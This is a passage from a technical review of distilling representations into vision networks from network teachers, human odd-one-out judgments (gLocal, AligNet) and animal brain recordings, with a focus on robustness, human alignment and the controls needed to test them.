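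Their theory describes what happens when a teacher is confident about such an image. Each training input contains either a feature $u$, which the student can learn, or a feature $v$, which the student cannot represent at all. The rest of the input is random noise. Let $z$ be the student's score for the correct label and $t$ the teacher's, and let $\sigma$ be the logistic function, which turns a score into a probability. The derivative of the distillation loss with respect to the student's score is

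$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z}=\sigma(z)-\sigma(t)$$

On an input that contains only $v$ and noise, the student starts near $z=0$, which corresponds to a probability of one half. If the teacher is also uncertain, $t=0$ and the derivative is close to zero, so the student learns little from that input. If the teacher recognizes $v$ and is confident, $\sigma(t)$ is close to 1 and the derivative is about −0.5. Training then pushes the student to raise its score, which it can do only by memorizing the noise in that image.

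Lee and Chung prove that the student learns $u$ in both cases. With the uncertain teacher, the student's response to noise stays small throughout a long but limited period of training, and its error under attack on new inputs containing $u$ approaches zero. With the confident teacher, the student memorizes noise from at least one image, which an attacker can exploit to raise its error to at least about one half. The confident teacher uses a real and robust feature that its student lacks, so the student's failure doesn't mean that the teacher is a worse network.

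Lee and Chung's experiments mostly suggest that students stay more robust when their teachers are uncertain about unlearnable images. When they replaced up to 20% of a set of learnable CIFAR-10 images with unlearnable ones, a ResNet-18 student lost robustness under a confident teacher but stayed stable under an uncertain one. They then compared two public teachers across five distillation methods. The teachers' average entropy on the unlearnable images was 0.06 and 1.88, where higher entropy means less certainty. Under a strong set of attacks, the confident teacher's students averaged 40.7% accuracy and the uncertain teacher's students averaged 50.6%. Under a simpler attack, the students' robust accuracy had fallen from its peak during training by 7.2 points with the confident teacher and 0.5 points with the uncertain one. Across a larger collection of teachers, entropy on these images predicted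 the students' robustness well, while more robust teachers tended to produce less robust students.

Public teachers differ in architecture and training data as well as confidence, so these comparisons do not isolate the cause. To isolate it, one could take a single confident teacher, soften its outputs on only the unlearnable images, and distill it again. The closest test Lee and Chung report is self-distillation, where an early version of a network kept its student from losing robustness late in training and an overfitted later version made the decline worse. The theorem also assumes a simplified two-layer student with no access to $v$, while a real student may represent such a feature weakly.

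These experiments train students to match outputs, but the mechanism would also be a concern for representation losses. A feature loss on the same images would train the student to reproduce the teacher's response to $v$ directly. A student that cannot represent $v$ could again lower the loss only by fitting noise, and a projector could not supply the missing feature.

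## Human similarity judgments as the teacher

A person can act as a teacher by judging which objects seem alike. In a common version of the task, the person sees three pictures and picks the odd one out. Someone who picks the lettuce from a lizard, a dog and a lettuce has judged the lizard and the dog to be the most similar pair. The person doesn't have to name categories or rate similarity numerically.

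The THINGS dataset contains about 4.7 million odd-one-out choices by 12,340 people, for pictures of 1,854 objects. Those pictures form more than a billion possible triplets, so people have judged fewer than one in 200. People also disagree with one another, so even a very good model can match only about 67% of the choices, compared with 33% for guessing.

To use the choices as a target, one needs the probability that a network would make the same ones. If $S_{ab}$ is the similarity between the network's activations for pictures $a$ and $b$, such as their inner product, then

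$$p(\text{pair } ab \text{ is most alike})=\frac{e^{S_{ab}}}{e^{S_{ij}}+e^{S_{ik}}+e^{S_{jk}}}$$

where $i$, $j$ and $k$ are the three pictures and $ab$ is one of the three pairs. The loss is the average of $-\log p$ for the pairs that people left together. This is a form of relational matching, and rotating all the activations does not change it.

### Why a naive fit does harm

Muttenthaler, Linhardt and colleagues (2023), in *Improving neural network representations using human similarity judgments*, froze pretrained image networks and learned a map $x'=Wx+b$ from their final activations $x$. The naive version of this method minimizes the odd-one-out loss plus a penalty $\lambda\|W\|_F^2$. It improves agreement with people but can erase distinctions that the judgments rarely depend on.

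For example, a hypothetical network might have two units. The first weakly separates animals from plants, and the second strongly separates green things from things of other colors. The network therefore groups a green lizard with lettuce. The table compares two ways to correct this grouping.

| Map | Lizard | Lettuce | Dog | Probability that the lettuce is odd | $\lVert W\rVert_F^2$ | Distance from a scaled identity |
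|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0.5, 1) | (−0.5, 1) | (0.5, −1) | 0.16 | 2 | 0 |
| First unit × 4 | (2, 1) | (−2, 1) | (2, −1) | 0.997 | 17 | 4.5 |
| First unit × 4, second removed | (2, 0) | (−2, 0) | (2, 0) | 0.999 | 16 | 8 |

The last map scores better under the naive objective because it fits the human choice slightly better and has a smaller penalty. But it gives the lizard and the dog identical activations, so no later classifier could tell them apart. The last column shows a different penalty, the squared distance between $W$ and the nearest multiple of the identity matrix, which is smaller for the map that keeps the second unit.

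The final method, gLocal, uses that penalty and adds a loss on local structure. For each ImageNet picture $i$, it converts the similarities to all other pictures into a probability distribution, which gives most weight to close neighbours when the temperature is low. If $P^*_{ij}$ is the probability of picture $j$ before the map and $P_{ij}$ the probability after it, then for $m$ pictures the objective is

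$$(1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{odd-one-out}}\;-\;\frac{\alpha}{m^2-m}\sum_{i\neq j}P^*_{ij}\log P_{ij}\;+\;\lambda\min_c\|W-cI\|_F^2$$

In a version of CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions, the naive map preserved the nearest neighbour of only 12.2% of pictures. The identity penalty alone raised this to 73.7%, and gLocal raised it to 76.3%, so the penalty accounted for most of the improvement.

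The next table shows the trade-off for two CLIP networks trained on different data. The few-shot score is average accuracy after training a classifier on five examples per class. Anomaly detection, scored by AUROC, means recognizing pictures that do not belong to a given class. All values are in percent.

| Network and test | Original | Naive | gLocal |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP: human odd-one-out choices | 46.71 | 60.13 | 60.05 |
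| CLIP: few-shot | 67.71 | 47.62 | 69.91 |
| CLIP: anomaly detection | 90.16 | 92.79 | 95.19 |
| CLIP on LAION-2B: human choices | 47.50 | 60.47 | 60.38 |
| CLIP on LAION-2B: few-shot | 71.10 | 50.71 | 72.27 |
| CLIP on LAION-2B: anomaly detection | 94.79 | 93.09 | 96.65 |

The naive map lowered few-shot accuracy by about 20 points, though it did not always harm anomaly detection. gLocal kept nearly all the agreement with people and improved both few-shot accuracy and anomaly detection. CKA would have been a poor guide here. It was higher between the gLocal and naive representations than between the gLocal and original ones, because the two maps had changed the largest directions in much the same way. The maps differed in the smaller directions, which barely affect CKA.

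The few-shot gains were largest where broad categories mattered. On Entity-13, which tests whether a network can assign unfamiliar kinds of objects to 13 broad classes, CLIP's accuracy rose from 65.3% to 71.9%. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 narrower classes, CLIP's accuracy rose by less than a percentage point, and that of the two LAION-trained networks fell slightly. Networks trained on ImageNet labels improved on the Entity tests but hardly anywhere else. Muttenthaler and colleagues suspect that these networks lack some of the concepts people use, in which case no linear map could recover them.

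They also fitted the map to deliberately wrong choices. This either changed nothing or substantially harmed performance, so the improvement depends on the content of the judgments. But the wrong choices contradict human judgments and so are not a neutral baseline. The control therefore cannot show whether human judgments work better than another sensible grouping, such as one taken from a dictionary of categories or from another network.

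### AligNet

A linear map can only reweight and mix features that a network already has. In *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025) wanted to change the networks themselves, which takes far more data than THINGS contains. Their method, AligNet, has three steps.

The first step was to build a teacher by fitting a map, with the identity penalty, to the activations of SigLIP-So400m, a large network trained on images and captions. The target was a probability for each of the three possible choices, estimated with a statistical model of how people respond, so the map also learned where people are unsure. The teacher's agreement with human choices in THINGS rose from 44.2% to 61.7%.

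In the second step, they used the teacher to label new triplets. They sorted about 1.28 million ImageNet pictures into 500 clusters by the teacher's activations, then drew ten million triplets, each with two pictures from one cluster and one from another. The teacher assigned probabilities to the three pairs in each triplet, without any human judgments of these triplets.

The third step distills those probabilities into students. If $s_T$ and $s_S$ hold the three similarities in the teacher and the student, the loss is

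$$L=\frac1B\sum_{\text{triplets}}\mathrm{KL}\bigl(\mathrm{softmax}(s_T)\,\|\,\mathrm{softmax}(s_S/100)\bigr)+\lambda\|\theta-\theta_0\|^2$$

where $B$ is the number of triplets in a batch, $\theta$ holds the student's weights and $\theta_0$ the values they had before fine-tuning. The second term keeps the student close to its pretrained state. The students were vision transformers that had learned by classification, by captioning, by matching images with text, or from images alone.

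To test the students, Muttenthaler and colleagues collected Levels, a new dataset of odd-one-out choices by 473 people. Broad triplets show pictures from three different categories, fine triplets show three pictures from one category, and boundary triplets show two pictures from one category and one from another. On broad triplets, the networks matched people's majority choice 36% to 57% of the time before AligNet and 66% to 69% afterwards. On fine triplets, most scored between 46% and 58% before, and all scored between 59% and 63% afterwards. The published paper gives 93.24% as the best score on boundary triplets, but it also reports a relative gain of 0.62% over a starting score of 93.67%, which implies 94.24%, the figure in the preprint.

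The students' broad scores exceed the human reliability of 61.9%, but the two measures are not directly comparable. Reliability compares one person's answer with the majority of four others, while a student's score compares its answer with the majority of all five. A student can also predict the typical answer without reproducing the variation among individuals.

The students' uncertainty also became more like people's. People take longer over difficult triplets, and on broad triplets the correlation between their response times and the students' uncertainty rose from at most 0.18 to about 0.5.

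On ordinary vision tasks, AligNet improved accuracy in 32 of 40 comparisons where a new classifier had only one example per class. It improved every model on the four BREEDS benchmarks, which test whether a classifier can recognize new kinds of thing within the broad classes it was trained on. It also raised accuracy by up to 9.5 percentage points on ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs that networks tend to misclassify.

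### The same distillation without human judgments

These comparisons with the original networks do not isolate the effect of the human judgments, because the students also trained on more pictures, with a strong new teacher and triplets chosen to contrast groups. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024) therefore repeated the distillation with the original SigLIP teacher, without the map fitted to human choices, in their preprint *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*.

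The next table averages their results over seven students. Choices are in percent, and the other rows are rank correlations with human similarity data. The last column is the average gain from the unaligned teacher divided by the average gain from the aligned one.

| Human data | Before | Unaligned teacher | Aligned teacher | Share of gain without human judgments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| THINGS choices | 41.5 | 48.2 | 61.1 | 34% |
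| Arranging objects, first dataset | 0.23 | 0.46 | 0.75 | 45% |
| Arranging objects, second dataset | 0.24 | 0.42 | 0.66 | 44% |
| Ratings across categories | 0.28 | 0.43 | 0.70 | 36% |
| Ratings within categories | 0.35 | 0.44 | 0.47 | 71% |
| Levels, broad | 44.5 | 54.7 | 67.5 | 45% |
| Levels, fine | 51.6 | 57.6 | 60.7 | 65% |
| Levels, boundary | 86.7 | 91.4 | 93.8 | 67% |

The human judgments account for more than half of the improvement in broad similarity, but about a third of the improvement within categories and at their boundaries. This makes sense, since most THINGS triplets show three unrelated objects, so they contain little information about the differences between, say, two kinds of bird.

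Individual students differed widely from these averages. On broad triplets, ViT-B, an ImageNet classifier, rose from 36.1% to 56.2% with the unaligned teacher and to 67.7% with the aligned one, so most of its gain needed no human data. DINOv2, which had learned from images alone, fell from 57.4% to 49.4% with the unaligned teacher and rose to 68.6% with the aligned one. The unaligned teacher scored only 50.2%, so DINOv2 had little to learn from it about broad categories. ViT-B ended up above that teacher, so some of its improvement probably came from the way the triplets contrasted clusters, or from features it already had, rather than from copying the teacher's similarities exactly.

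Muttenthaler and colleagues also fitted a linear map from THINGS directly to each student, without distillation. For a smaller SigLIP student, this raised agreement with THINGS choices from 43.2% to 61.5%, close to AligNet's 62.5%. For ViT-B, the map alone gave 45.5%, the unaligned teacher 47.5%, and AligNet 60.5%. The SigLIP student already had most of the features that people seem to use and only needed to reweight them. ViT-B apparently also needed to acquire such features from the network teacher.

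Human judgments contributed much less to one-shot classification. Students of the aligned and unaligned teachers differed far less from each other than AligNet students did from the original networks, though the aligned teacher still had a small, consistent advantage ($p<0.01$). Muttenthaler and colleagues attribute the few-shot improvements largely to the teacher network and the distillation method. The gLocal results also fit a modest human contribution, since a map fitted to the judgments, without a second network as a teacher, raised average few-shot accuracy by one or two points.

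The preprint gives no results with the unaligned teacher for BREEDS or ImageNet-A, so it is unknown how much of those gains came from the human data. Muttenthaler and colleagues note that even SigLIP-So400m, the network behind the teacher, improved on BREEDS after AligNet training, and that some students outperformed it on one of the benchmarks. They take this to suggest that the human data mattered more there. But networks can improve through self-distillation without new knowledge, and the contrasting triplets would favour broad groups in any case.

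The BREEDS result is also a weaker test of unfamiliar inputs than it appears. The benchmarks are built from ImageNet classes, and AligNet draws its triplets from the whole ImageNet training set. The new classifier has never trained on the held-out kinds of animal or object, but the student has already trained on the teacher's similarity judgments about pictures of them. A network trained from random weights on AligNet alone did nearly as well on BREEDS as the pretrained students, but it reached only about 27% on one-shot ImageNet classification, compared with 56% for a SigLIP student of the same size.

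### How a human teacher differs from a network

A network teacher can label any input, but the THINGS dataset contains only people's choices among triplets drawn from 1,854 pictures. It has no human activations, and no human output head that could turn a matched representation into the answers a person would give. In the tests of few-shot learning and distribution shift, researchers fit a new classifier to the student's activations using ordinary labels. Rotating the student's representation therefore doesn't reduce its performance, as the theory of matched representations predicts, but the classifier learns its decisions from the labels rather than from a human output head.

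So few pictures are also a poor basis for training a large network directly. When Muttenthaler and colleagues fine-tuned students on the THINGS choices, one-shot ImageNet accuracy nearly always fell below that of the original network. These students also agreed with the THINGS choices less than students trained with AligNet did, which the researchers attribute to overfitting. The surrogate teacher solves this problem by extending the judgments to new pictures, but it relies on SigLIP's features to do so. The similarities AligNet teaches for ImageNet pictures are predictions of what people would say, and the student also learns the teacher's prediction errors.

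One check suggests that the predictions often hold up. Muttenthaler and colleagues selected the 200 pairs of pictures on which the aligned and unaligned versions of ViT-B disagreed most, with the pictures in each pair both from the same ImageNet category. They asked 49 people to rate how similar each pair was in content. Every participant gave higher average ratings to the pairs that the aligned version placed closer together. The ratings correlated at 0.64 with that version's similarities and at −0.12 with the unaligned version's, which was not significantly different from zero. The unaligned version seemed to rely more on colour and style. However, the instructions told participants to ignore superficial visual features, which favoured the kind of similarity that AligNet was built to capture.

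The surrogate also learns one set of probabilities for everyone, so it represents an average person, although individuals and cultures may differ. It gives a pair of pictures the same similarity whatever the third picture is. A person might group a red car with a red apple when the third picture is a blue chair, but judge the car and apple to be dissimilar when the third picture is a truck. Muttenthaler and colleagues name this missing context as a limitation, and *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment* (2026) addresses it.

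### Human-like categories and human-like behaviour

There is good evidence that AligNet students group objects more as people do. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) compared nine AligNet models with their original versions and found that accuracy in predicting human choices within triplets rose from 0.480 to 0.579. The AligNet models also predicted activity in a visual area of the brain somewhat better. This is a useful separate check on the overall gain, but it did not include a control with students trained from an unaligned teacher.

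*Extremely coarse learning objectives induce human-aligned representations in AI vision models* (2026) suggests that such groupings can also be produced without human similarity judgments. Networks trained on very broad class labels matched THINGS similarities better than a wide range of pretrained networks, many of which had used far more data. Broad labels also come from people, but they take much less work to collect than millions of similarity choices. A direct comparison with AligNet students would help to show what the similarity choices add beyond broad categories such as "animal", which includes both lizards and dogs.

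The Max Planck Society's *Artificial intelligence that mimics human thinking* describes the result much more broadly than these tests support. Similarity judgments and response times cover a small part of human vision. On a test of how people perceive small distorted patches of an image, AligNet changed the networks' early layers very little, and one student became worse on part of the test. *MAME*, a study that used people's perceptual feedback, found that networks could resemble people in high-level features and still differ from them in low-level processing.

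Robustness gains were uneven as well. Muttenthaler and colleagues report average improvements of 5.6 points on ImageNet-A, 1.8 on corrupted pictures and 1.4 on drawings, sculptures and similar renditions, though the SigLIP students were slightly worse on the last two. These scores measure how often a student is right. Testing whether it also makes the same mistakes as people would require recording people's answers to the same difficult pictures and comparing the errors, as Ojha and colleagues did with network teachers.

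*Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) found that networks closer to people's broad similarity judgments tended to have features that people could interpret more easily. It found no significant relation for fine-grained judgments, though the correlations were too uncertain to rule one out. The study compared existing networks that differ in many ways, so it does not show that training a network on human judgments would make it easier to interpret.

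Experiments on human attention offer a better way to isolate the effect of the human data. *Cognitive Alignment At No Cost* (2026) trained a vision transformer on records of where people look in pictures, and a control on the same records shuffled among the pictures. The network trained on the correct records predicted human gaze better than the control on all five measures, so the gain depended on where people had looked in each picture. An equivalent test for AligNet would shuffle the object names in THINGS before fitting the teacher's map, then distill as usual and measure accuracy on BREEDS and ImageNet-A.

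## Brain recordings as the teacher

Researchers can record how neurons in the visual cortex of a mouse or monkey respond to pictures, instead of asking people which pictures look alike. Each picture produces a vector of responses, so the recordings form a matrix like a network's activations, and the same matching losses apply with little change. Animals tolerate noise and small distortions that ruin a network's predictions, and several groups have hoped that networks trained to match the recordings would acquire this tolerance. Many of these networks did become more robust, but researchers dispute whether the brain's way of representing the pictures caused the improvement or whether some other target would have worked as well.

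### Mouse cortex as a regularizer

Li, Brendel and colleagues (2019), in *Learning From Brains How to Regularize Machines*, showed greyscale ImageNet pictures to awake mice and recorded about 8,000 neurons at a time in the primary visual cortex (V1), the first cortical area that processes vision. The mice saw most pictures only once per session. Neurons respond quite differently to the same picture from one showing to the next, so similarities computed from single showings correlated at only 0.39 with averages over repeated showings.

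The researchers therefore trained a small convolutional network to predict each neuron's response from the picture, the mouse's pupil and its running speed. Similarities computed from these predictions correlated at 0.73 with the averages. To compute them, Li and colleagues gave reliable neurons more weight, centred the responses, scaled each picture's vector to length one and took inner products. For pictures $i$ and $j$, the loss is

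$$L=L_{\text{label}}+\alpha\left[\operatorname{arctanh}S^{\text{student}}_{ij}-\operatorname{arctanh}S^{\text{neural}}_{ij}\right]^2$$

This loss is close to a CKA loss when similarities are not near ±1. Near those extremes, the arctanh stretches differences, so confusing 0.8 with 0.9 adds about 14 times as much to the loss as confusing 0 with 0.1. The student's similarity is a weighted average over five layers, with learned weights. Training usually put all the weight on one fairly early layer.

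The student, a ResNet-18, learned to classify greyscale CIFAR-10 pictures from labels while matching the cortical similarities on the ImageNet pictures. At the highest noise level, it classified about 50% of test pictures correctly, against about 20% without the matching loss, and it lost only a little accuracy on clean pictures. As controls, Li and colleagues used a shuffled similarity matrix and the similarities from the layer of an ImageNet-trained VGG-19 that earlier work had found to be most like V1. Both made the student more robust to noise, but less so than the cortical target.

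The adversarial tests gave the same ranking. The table shows the median size of the smallest perturbation that changed the student's answer, measured by the largest change to any pixel and by the Euclidean length of the whole perturbation.

| Target of the matching loss | Largest pixel change | Overall length |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0025 | 0.09 |
| VGG features | 0.0028 | 0.11 |
| Shuffled cortical similarities | 0.0030 | 0.11 |
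| Cortical similarities | 0.0034 | 0.13 |

The shuffled target produced about half of the gain on either measure, so only the other half depended on which pictures evoke similar responses in the mouse cortex. All of these perturbations are tiny. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, even 0.0034 is less than one step on the 256-level brightness scale of an ordinary image file. Adversarial training, which is designed to resist this kind of attack, raised the figure to 0.029.

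Similarities taken directly from the recordings, without the predictive network, did not give the same robustness to noise. Li and colleagues attribute this to the variability of the neurons, and they suggest treating the shuffled matrix as the output of a badly trained predictive network. But even a badly trained convolutional network computes its output from the picture, so it tends to give similar pictures similar responses, a relationship that shuffling destroys. The successful target combined the mouse's responses with the smoothing of the convolutional network, and the shuffled control removed the contribution of both. An untrained predictive network of the same design would be a fairer control, since random networks can be useful teachers in output distillation too.

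### Similarities computed from pixels

V1 neurons respond to edges and other simple features, so two pictures with similar pixels should produce similar responses there. Attias, Pehlevan and Obeid (2024), in *Pixel-Based Similarities as an Alternative to Neural Data*, computed the cosine similarity between the centred pixels of each pair of pictures and found a correlation of 0.83 with the cortical similarities from the predictive network. Pixel similarity thus accounts for about 69% of the variance in the cortical target, and anything specific to the mouse would have to be in the remaining 31% or so.

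They then repeated the mouse experiment with pixel similarities as the target. These gave some protection against random noise and against the Boundary Attack, which looks for a small harmful change using only the network's answers. They did not protect the student against perturbations made by the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which changes every pixel by the same small amount in the direction that raises the loss:

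$$x'=x+\epsilon\,\operatorname{sign}(\nabla_xL)$$

Here the researchers computed the change on an unregularized network and applied it to the student, a procedure known as a transfer attack.

A cruder version of the target worked better. Attias and colleagues replaced pixel similarities above a threshold, usually 0.8, with a value close to 1, those below −0.8 with a value close to −1, and the rest with 0. The student must then give nearly identical pictures nearly identical representations, and place most other pairs at right angles. Students trained this way were about as robust to noise and to both attacks as those trained on the cortical similarities. As few as 100 pictures gave a meaningful gain.

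Neither kind of student was protected against SimBA, an attack that changes one pixel or one frequency component at a time and keeps the changes that reduce the network's confidence. The pixel-trained students were best at resisting corruptions made of fine detail, and the perturbations that did fool them contained relatively more broad, gradual variation in brightness. Attias and colleagues point out that earlier work found a similar reliance on coarse information in networks trained on neural data. A plausible explanation of the mouse result is therefore that the loss trains a student to ignore fine detail, an effect that many other targets could also produce.

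Mouse recordings are therefore not necessary for this much robustness. They may still have contributed something, because plain pixel similarities, the part of the cortical target that Attias and colleagues measured, did not do as well as the full cortical target. The threshold made up the difference, and they selected it partly by checking that it increased robustness. Two targets can also make a student equally robust in different ways. One could test for a specific contribution from the mouse by regressing pixel similarity out of the cortical similarities and training on what is left.

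Their attacks also had no access to the student's own gradients. A stronger attacker might separate students that look equally robust in these tests.

### Shuffled recordings from monkeys

Pirlot, Gerum and colleagues (2022), in *Improving the Accuracy and Robustness of CNNs*, used recordings from the V1 of three anaesthetized monkeys, with about 100 neurons in each of ten sessions. The monkeys saw 956 images, including both natural pictures and striped patterns, 20 times each. The matching loss was deep canonical correlation analysis. One small network $f$ transforms the student's activations $s$, another small network $g$ transforms the neural responses $t$, and the loss rewards correlation between their ten outputs:

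$$L=(1-\lambda)\,L_{\text{label}}-\frac{\lambda}{10}\sum_{c=1}^{10}\operatorname{corr}\bigl(f_c(s),\,g_c(t)\bigr)$$

The method in effect puts a nonlinear projector on each side. It can ignore unreliable neurons, which a direct comparison of similarities cannot do, but it also leaves the student much freer to arrange its activations differently from the monkey's.

This loss raised the CIFAR-100 accuracy of CORnet-Z, a small image network, from 47.4% to 52.3%. The network's mistakes also became more reasonable, in that it more often chose the right one of 20 broad groups (64.5% against 59%). But when Pirlot and colleagues shuffled the recordings among the pictures, accuracy stayed within 0.4 points of the result with the real data, so at least nine-tenths of the gain did not depend on how the monkeys responded to particular pictures. Random numbers did almost as well, whether or not they matched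 the mean and spread of the neural data. On a larger network, a ResNet-50, the real recordings improved accuracy by only about half a point.

The researchers leave open why random targets help, but the training schedule suggests a possible reason. Training went through the 956 pictures 20 times for every pass through CIFAR-100, or 2,000 times in total. A student that can tell all 956 pictures apart can learn to correlate with any fixed set of numbers attached to them, so the loss may reward keeping pictures distinct, which could also help with classification.

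Robustness depended more on the real data. Under FGSM attacks of low to moderate strength, the student trained on real recordings was more accurate than the one trained on shuffled recordings, and both were more accurate than the unregularized network. Under stronger attacks, the student trained on shuffled recordings became less accurate than the unregularized network, and students trained on random numbers became more accurate than the one trained on real recordings. This last result makes it hard to attribute robustness to the monkey recordings.

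The study also used only one attack, FGSM, which is weak because it takes a single step. If the gradient at the original picture points in an unhelpful direction, FGSM fails even when a search in many small steps would find an error nearby. The real recordings may have made the student robust, or they may only have made its gradients less useful to this attack.

The next table shows how much of each gain also appeared with the control targets. A dash means the experiments did not include that control.

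| Gain from the neural target | Shuffled | Random numbers | Pixels | Another network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse V1: accuracy under noise | Part | — | Plain, part; thresholded, about all | Part |
| Mouse V1: resistance to attacks | About half | — | Thresholded, about all, under two black-box attacks | A third to a half |
| Monkey V1: accuracy | At least nine-tenths | Nearly as much | — | — |
| Monkey V1: resistance to FGSM | Part | Less under weak attacks, more under strong ones | — | — |

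### Macaque inferior temporal cortex

V1 is an early stage of vision, and matching an early layer leaves the rest of the network free to do something else. *Aligning Model and Macaque Inferior Temporal Cortex Representations Improves Model-to-Human Behavioral Alignment* (Dapello, Kar and colleagues, 2023) used a much later stage, the inferior temporal cortex (IT). Earlier work had shown that activity across many IT neurons predicts which objects a primate will recognize. The team recorded from electrode arrays in the IT of six macaques and fine-tuned a whole network to match the recordings while keeping its accuracy on object recognition.

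Dapello and colleagues ran the brain experiment closest to CKA distillation. They trained CORnet-S, a network whose layers correspond to stages of primate vision, with a CKA loss on its IT layer. They used recordings from three of the animals for training and measured the network's similarity to IT in others. By varying the weight of the loss and the random seed, they produced 30 networks, some much more IT-like than others.

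The more IT-like networks made errors more like people's on individual pictures and resisted adversarial attacks better. Testing on new animals makes it unlikely that the networks had only learned the quirks of a few monkeys. The error patterns are better evidence of inheritance than the robustness is, because a network can become robust in ways that no animal shares. The attacks were also very small. Their radius of 1/1020 is a quarter of one brightness level and 1/32 of the radius that Shao and colleagues used with network teachers (8/255).

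The improvements carried over to pictures with different visual statistics, but not to kinds of object missing from the IT training set. This suggests that the gains depended on the content of the matching data, because a loss that merely made the network less sensitive to fine detail should have helped somewhat with every kind of object. The result does not show that the gains depended on using monkey recordings, since matching another network on the same pictures might have had the same limit.

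A correlation across these 30 networks is stronger evidence than one across unrelated networks, because the researchers set the loss weight themselves. But a higher weight both makes the network more like IT and constrains training more strongly. The correlation alone cannot separate these effects, but a comparison with shuffled or random targets at the same weights can.

Brain recordings may also transfer less robustness to a student than people assume. *Adversarially-trained artificial neurons are more robust than biological neurons* (2022), by Guo and colleagues, measured how much small adversarial changes to a picture altered responses at recording sites in IT, and found that units in adversarially trained networks were less sensitive. *A comment on Guo et al. (2022)* (2022) disputes the implication that primate vision lacks robustness. If the cortex represents pictures in the joint activity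 of a very large population, a small sample of neurons may miss a substantial part of that code. Either IT neurons are not especially robust, or the recordings leave out part of what makes the animal robust, which a student trained to match the recordings cannot learn.

### Why correlations between networks cannot settle the question

Another approach is to test whether existing networks that are more brain-like or human-like are also more robust. This is difficult partly because the usual alignment score, which measures how well a network's features predict neural responses to natural pictures, hardly distinguishes between networks. *Only Brains Align with Brains* (2026) found that many distinct models were equivalent by this kind of score. It proposes a stricter criterion, which requires a model of one brain region to also reproduce that region's pattern of similarity to other regions.

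Networks that predict brain responses equally well can differ greatly in robustness. *Feature accentuation along the encoding axes of IT neurons uncovers hidden differences in model-brain alignment* compared a ResNet-50 with an adversarially robust version of it. The two predicted IT responses to natural pictures almost equally well. The researchers then used each network to synthesize pictures meant to drive particular neurons up or down, with very different success. *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes in robustified, but not standard, ANN-based brain models* (2025) helps explain this by showing that in a standard network, an imperceptible change to a picture can greatly change the predicted brain response. Scores on natural pictures miss this because they never compare a picture with slightly altered versions of itself. For the same reason, a student can match a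 robust teacher's outputs without inheriting its robustness.

Similarity scores also mix features that matter for a decision with features that do not. Qian, Geisler and Wei (2025) address this with decision-variable correlation, which they apply to image-classification networks and to recordings from monkey IT and a neighbouring area, V4. They decode a classification decision from each system's internal activity as a graded value for each image, then correlate the two systems' values. In the lost-feature example, a decoder for $b$ would get nothing useful from the student that lost it, so that student's decision-variable correlation with the teacher would be about zero despite the high CKA.

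Human behaviour gives a more direct comparison. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) took four adversarially trained ImageNet classifiers and searched for pictures on which two of them confidently disagreed, using an image generator to keep the pictures object-like. Sixty people then each viewed 168 of the 1,008 pictures and chose between the two classifiers' categories for each one.

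On pictures aimed at a given classifier, that classifier agreed with individual participants 48.6% to 51.3% of the time, while the majority of the other participants agreed with them 85.0% to 86.8% of the time. The classifiers' scores are weaker evidence against them than they look, because the average over the four had to be 50%. Two classifiers always disagreed about each picture, so exactly one of them matched any given answer. One classifier could still have scored far above the others if people drew the line between categories where it did, but all four stayed close to 50%.

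Reznik and colleagues also tested 17 other robust classifiers that had no part in making the pictures, which avoids this problem. These classifiers agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time on average, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time, so a network can be robust without categorizing pictures as people do. The classifiers that withstood attacks better were not detectably closer to people, but with only 17 of them, a correlation would have had to be about 0.5 or more to be significant, and a moderate relation could have gone unnoticed. Because all 17 were robust, the comparison cannot show whether robust networks are more human-like than ordinary ones, though other work that Reznik and colleagues cite suggests that they are in some respects.

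That finding concerns the opposite direction from the brain experiments, which test whether making a network more brain-like makes it more robust. Even a positive correlation between alignment and robustness would not show that it does. Suppose a network's robustness is $R=Z$, where $Z$ is how much it ignores fine detail, and its alignment score is $A=Z+U$, where $U$ is some other feature it shares with the cortex. If $Z$ and $U$ are independent and have equal variance, $A$ and $R$ correlate at $1/\sqrt2\approx0.71$ across networks. But a matching loss that raised $A$ by increasing $U$ would not change robustness.

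Alignment can also cause robustness even when the two are uncorrelated across networks. Suppose $R=A+W$, where $W$ is the effect of the rest of the training recipe. If the more aligned networks happen to have had weaker recipes, so that $W$ is $-A$ plus noise, then $R$ is just noise and does not correlate with $A$. Raising $A$ in any one network while leaving the rest of its recipe alone would still make it more robust. Existing networks differ in architecture, data and training method all at once, so Reznik and colleagues make no causal claims about the differences between theirs. Only an experiment that changes the target and holds everything else fixed can show what effect the target has.

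### A sufficient set of controls

Such an experiment would train the same network with the same matching loss on the same pictures and change only the target. Each control target would keep some properties of the neural target and remove others.

| Target | Properties it shares with the neural target | If the neural target does better |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | The matching loss helps, for whatever reason |
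| Random responses | Number of pictures and neurons | The structure of the neural data matters |
| Recordings shuffled among pictures | Overall distribution of similarities | It matters which pictures the brain treats as alike |
| Pixel similarities, plain and thresholded | Simple visual resemblance | The brain adds something beyond low-level resemblance |
| Another network, trained or untrained | Features of a working or random visual system | The brain adds something beyond what a network supplies |

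The shuffling has to move whole pictures, not single entries of the similarity matrix. Suppose pictures A and B have a similarity of 1, as do C and D, and all other pairs have 0. Moving the second 1 from C and D to A and C makes the target impossible, because A would be identical to both B and C, while B and C would still have a similarity of 0. Relabelling the pictures keeps the target achievable and leaves the eigenvalues of the matrix unchanged. If the neural target comes from a predictive network, as in the mouse experiment, the untrained control should have the same architecture as that network. The trained control serves the same purpose as the unaligned teacher did for AligNet.

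The targets also need equal tuning. A loss weight that suits the recordings may be too weak or too strong for random numbers, so every target should get the same number of trials over the same range of weights. Researchers should choose the weight on validation pictures, among settings that reduce ordinary accuracy by the same small amount, and use different attacks in the final test. It also helps to report how closely each student matched its target on new pictures. If a student trained on neural data improves without matching the brain any better on new pictures, its improvement is unlikely to come from what the brain represents.

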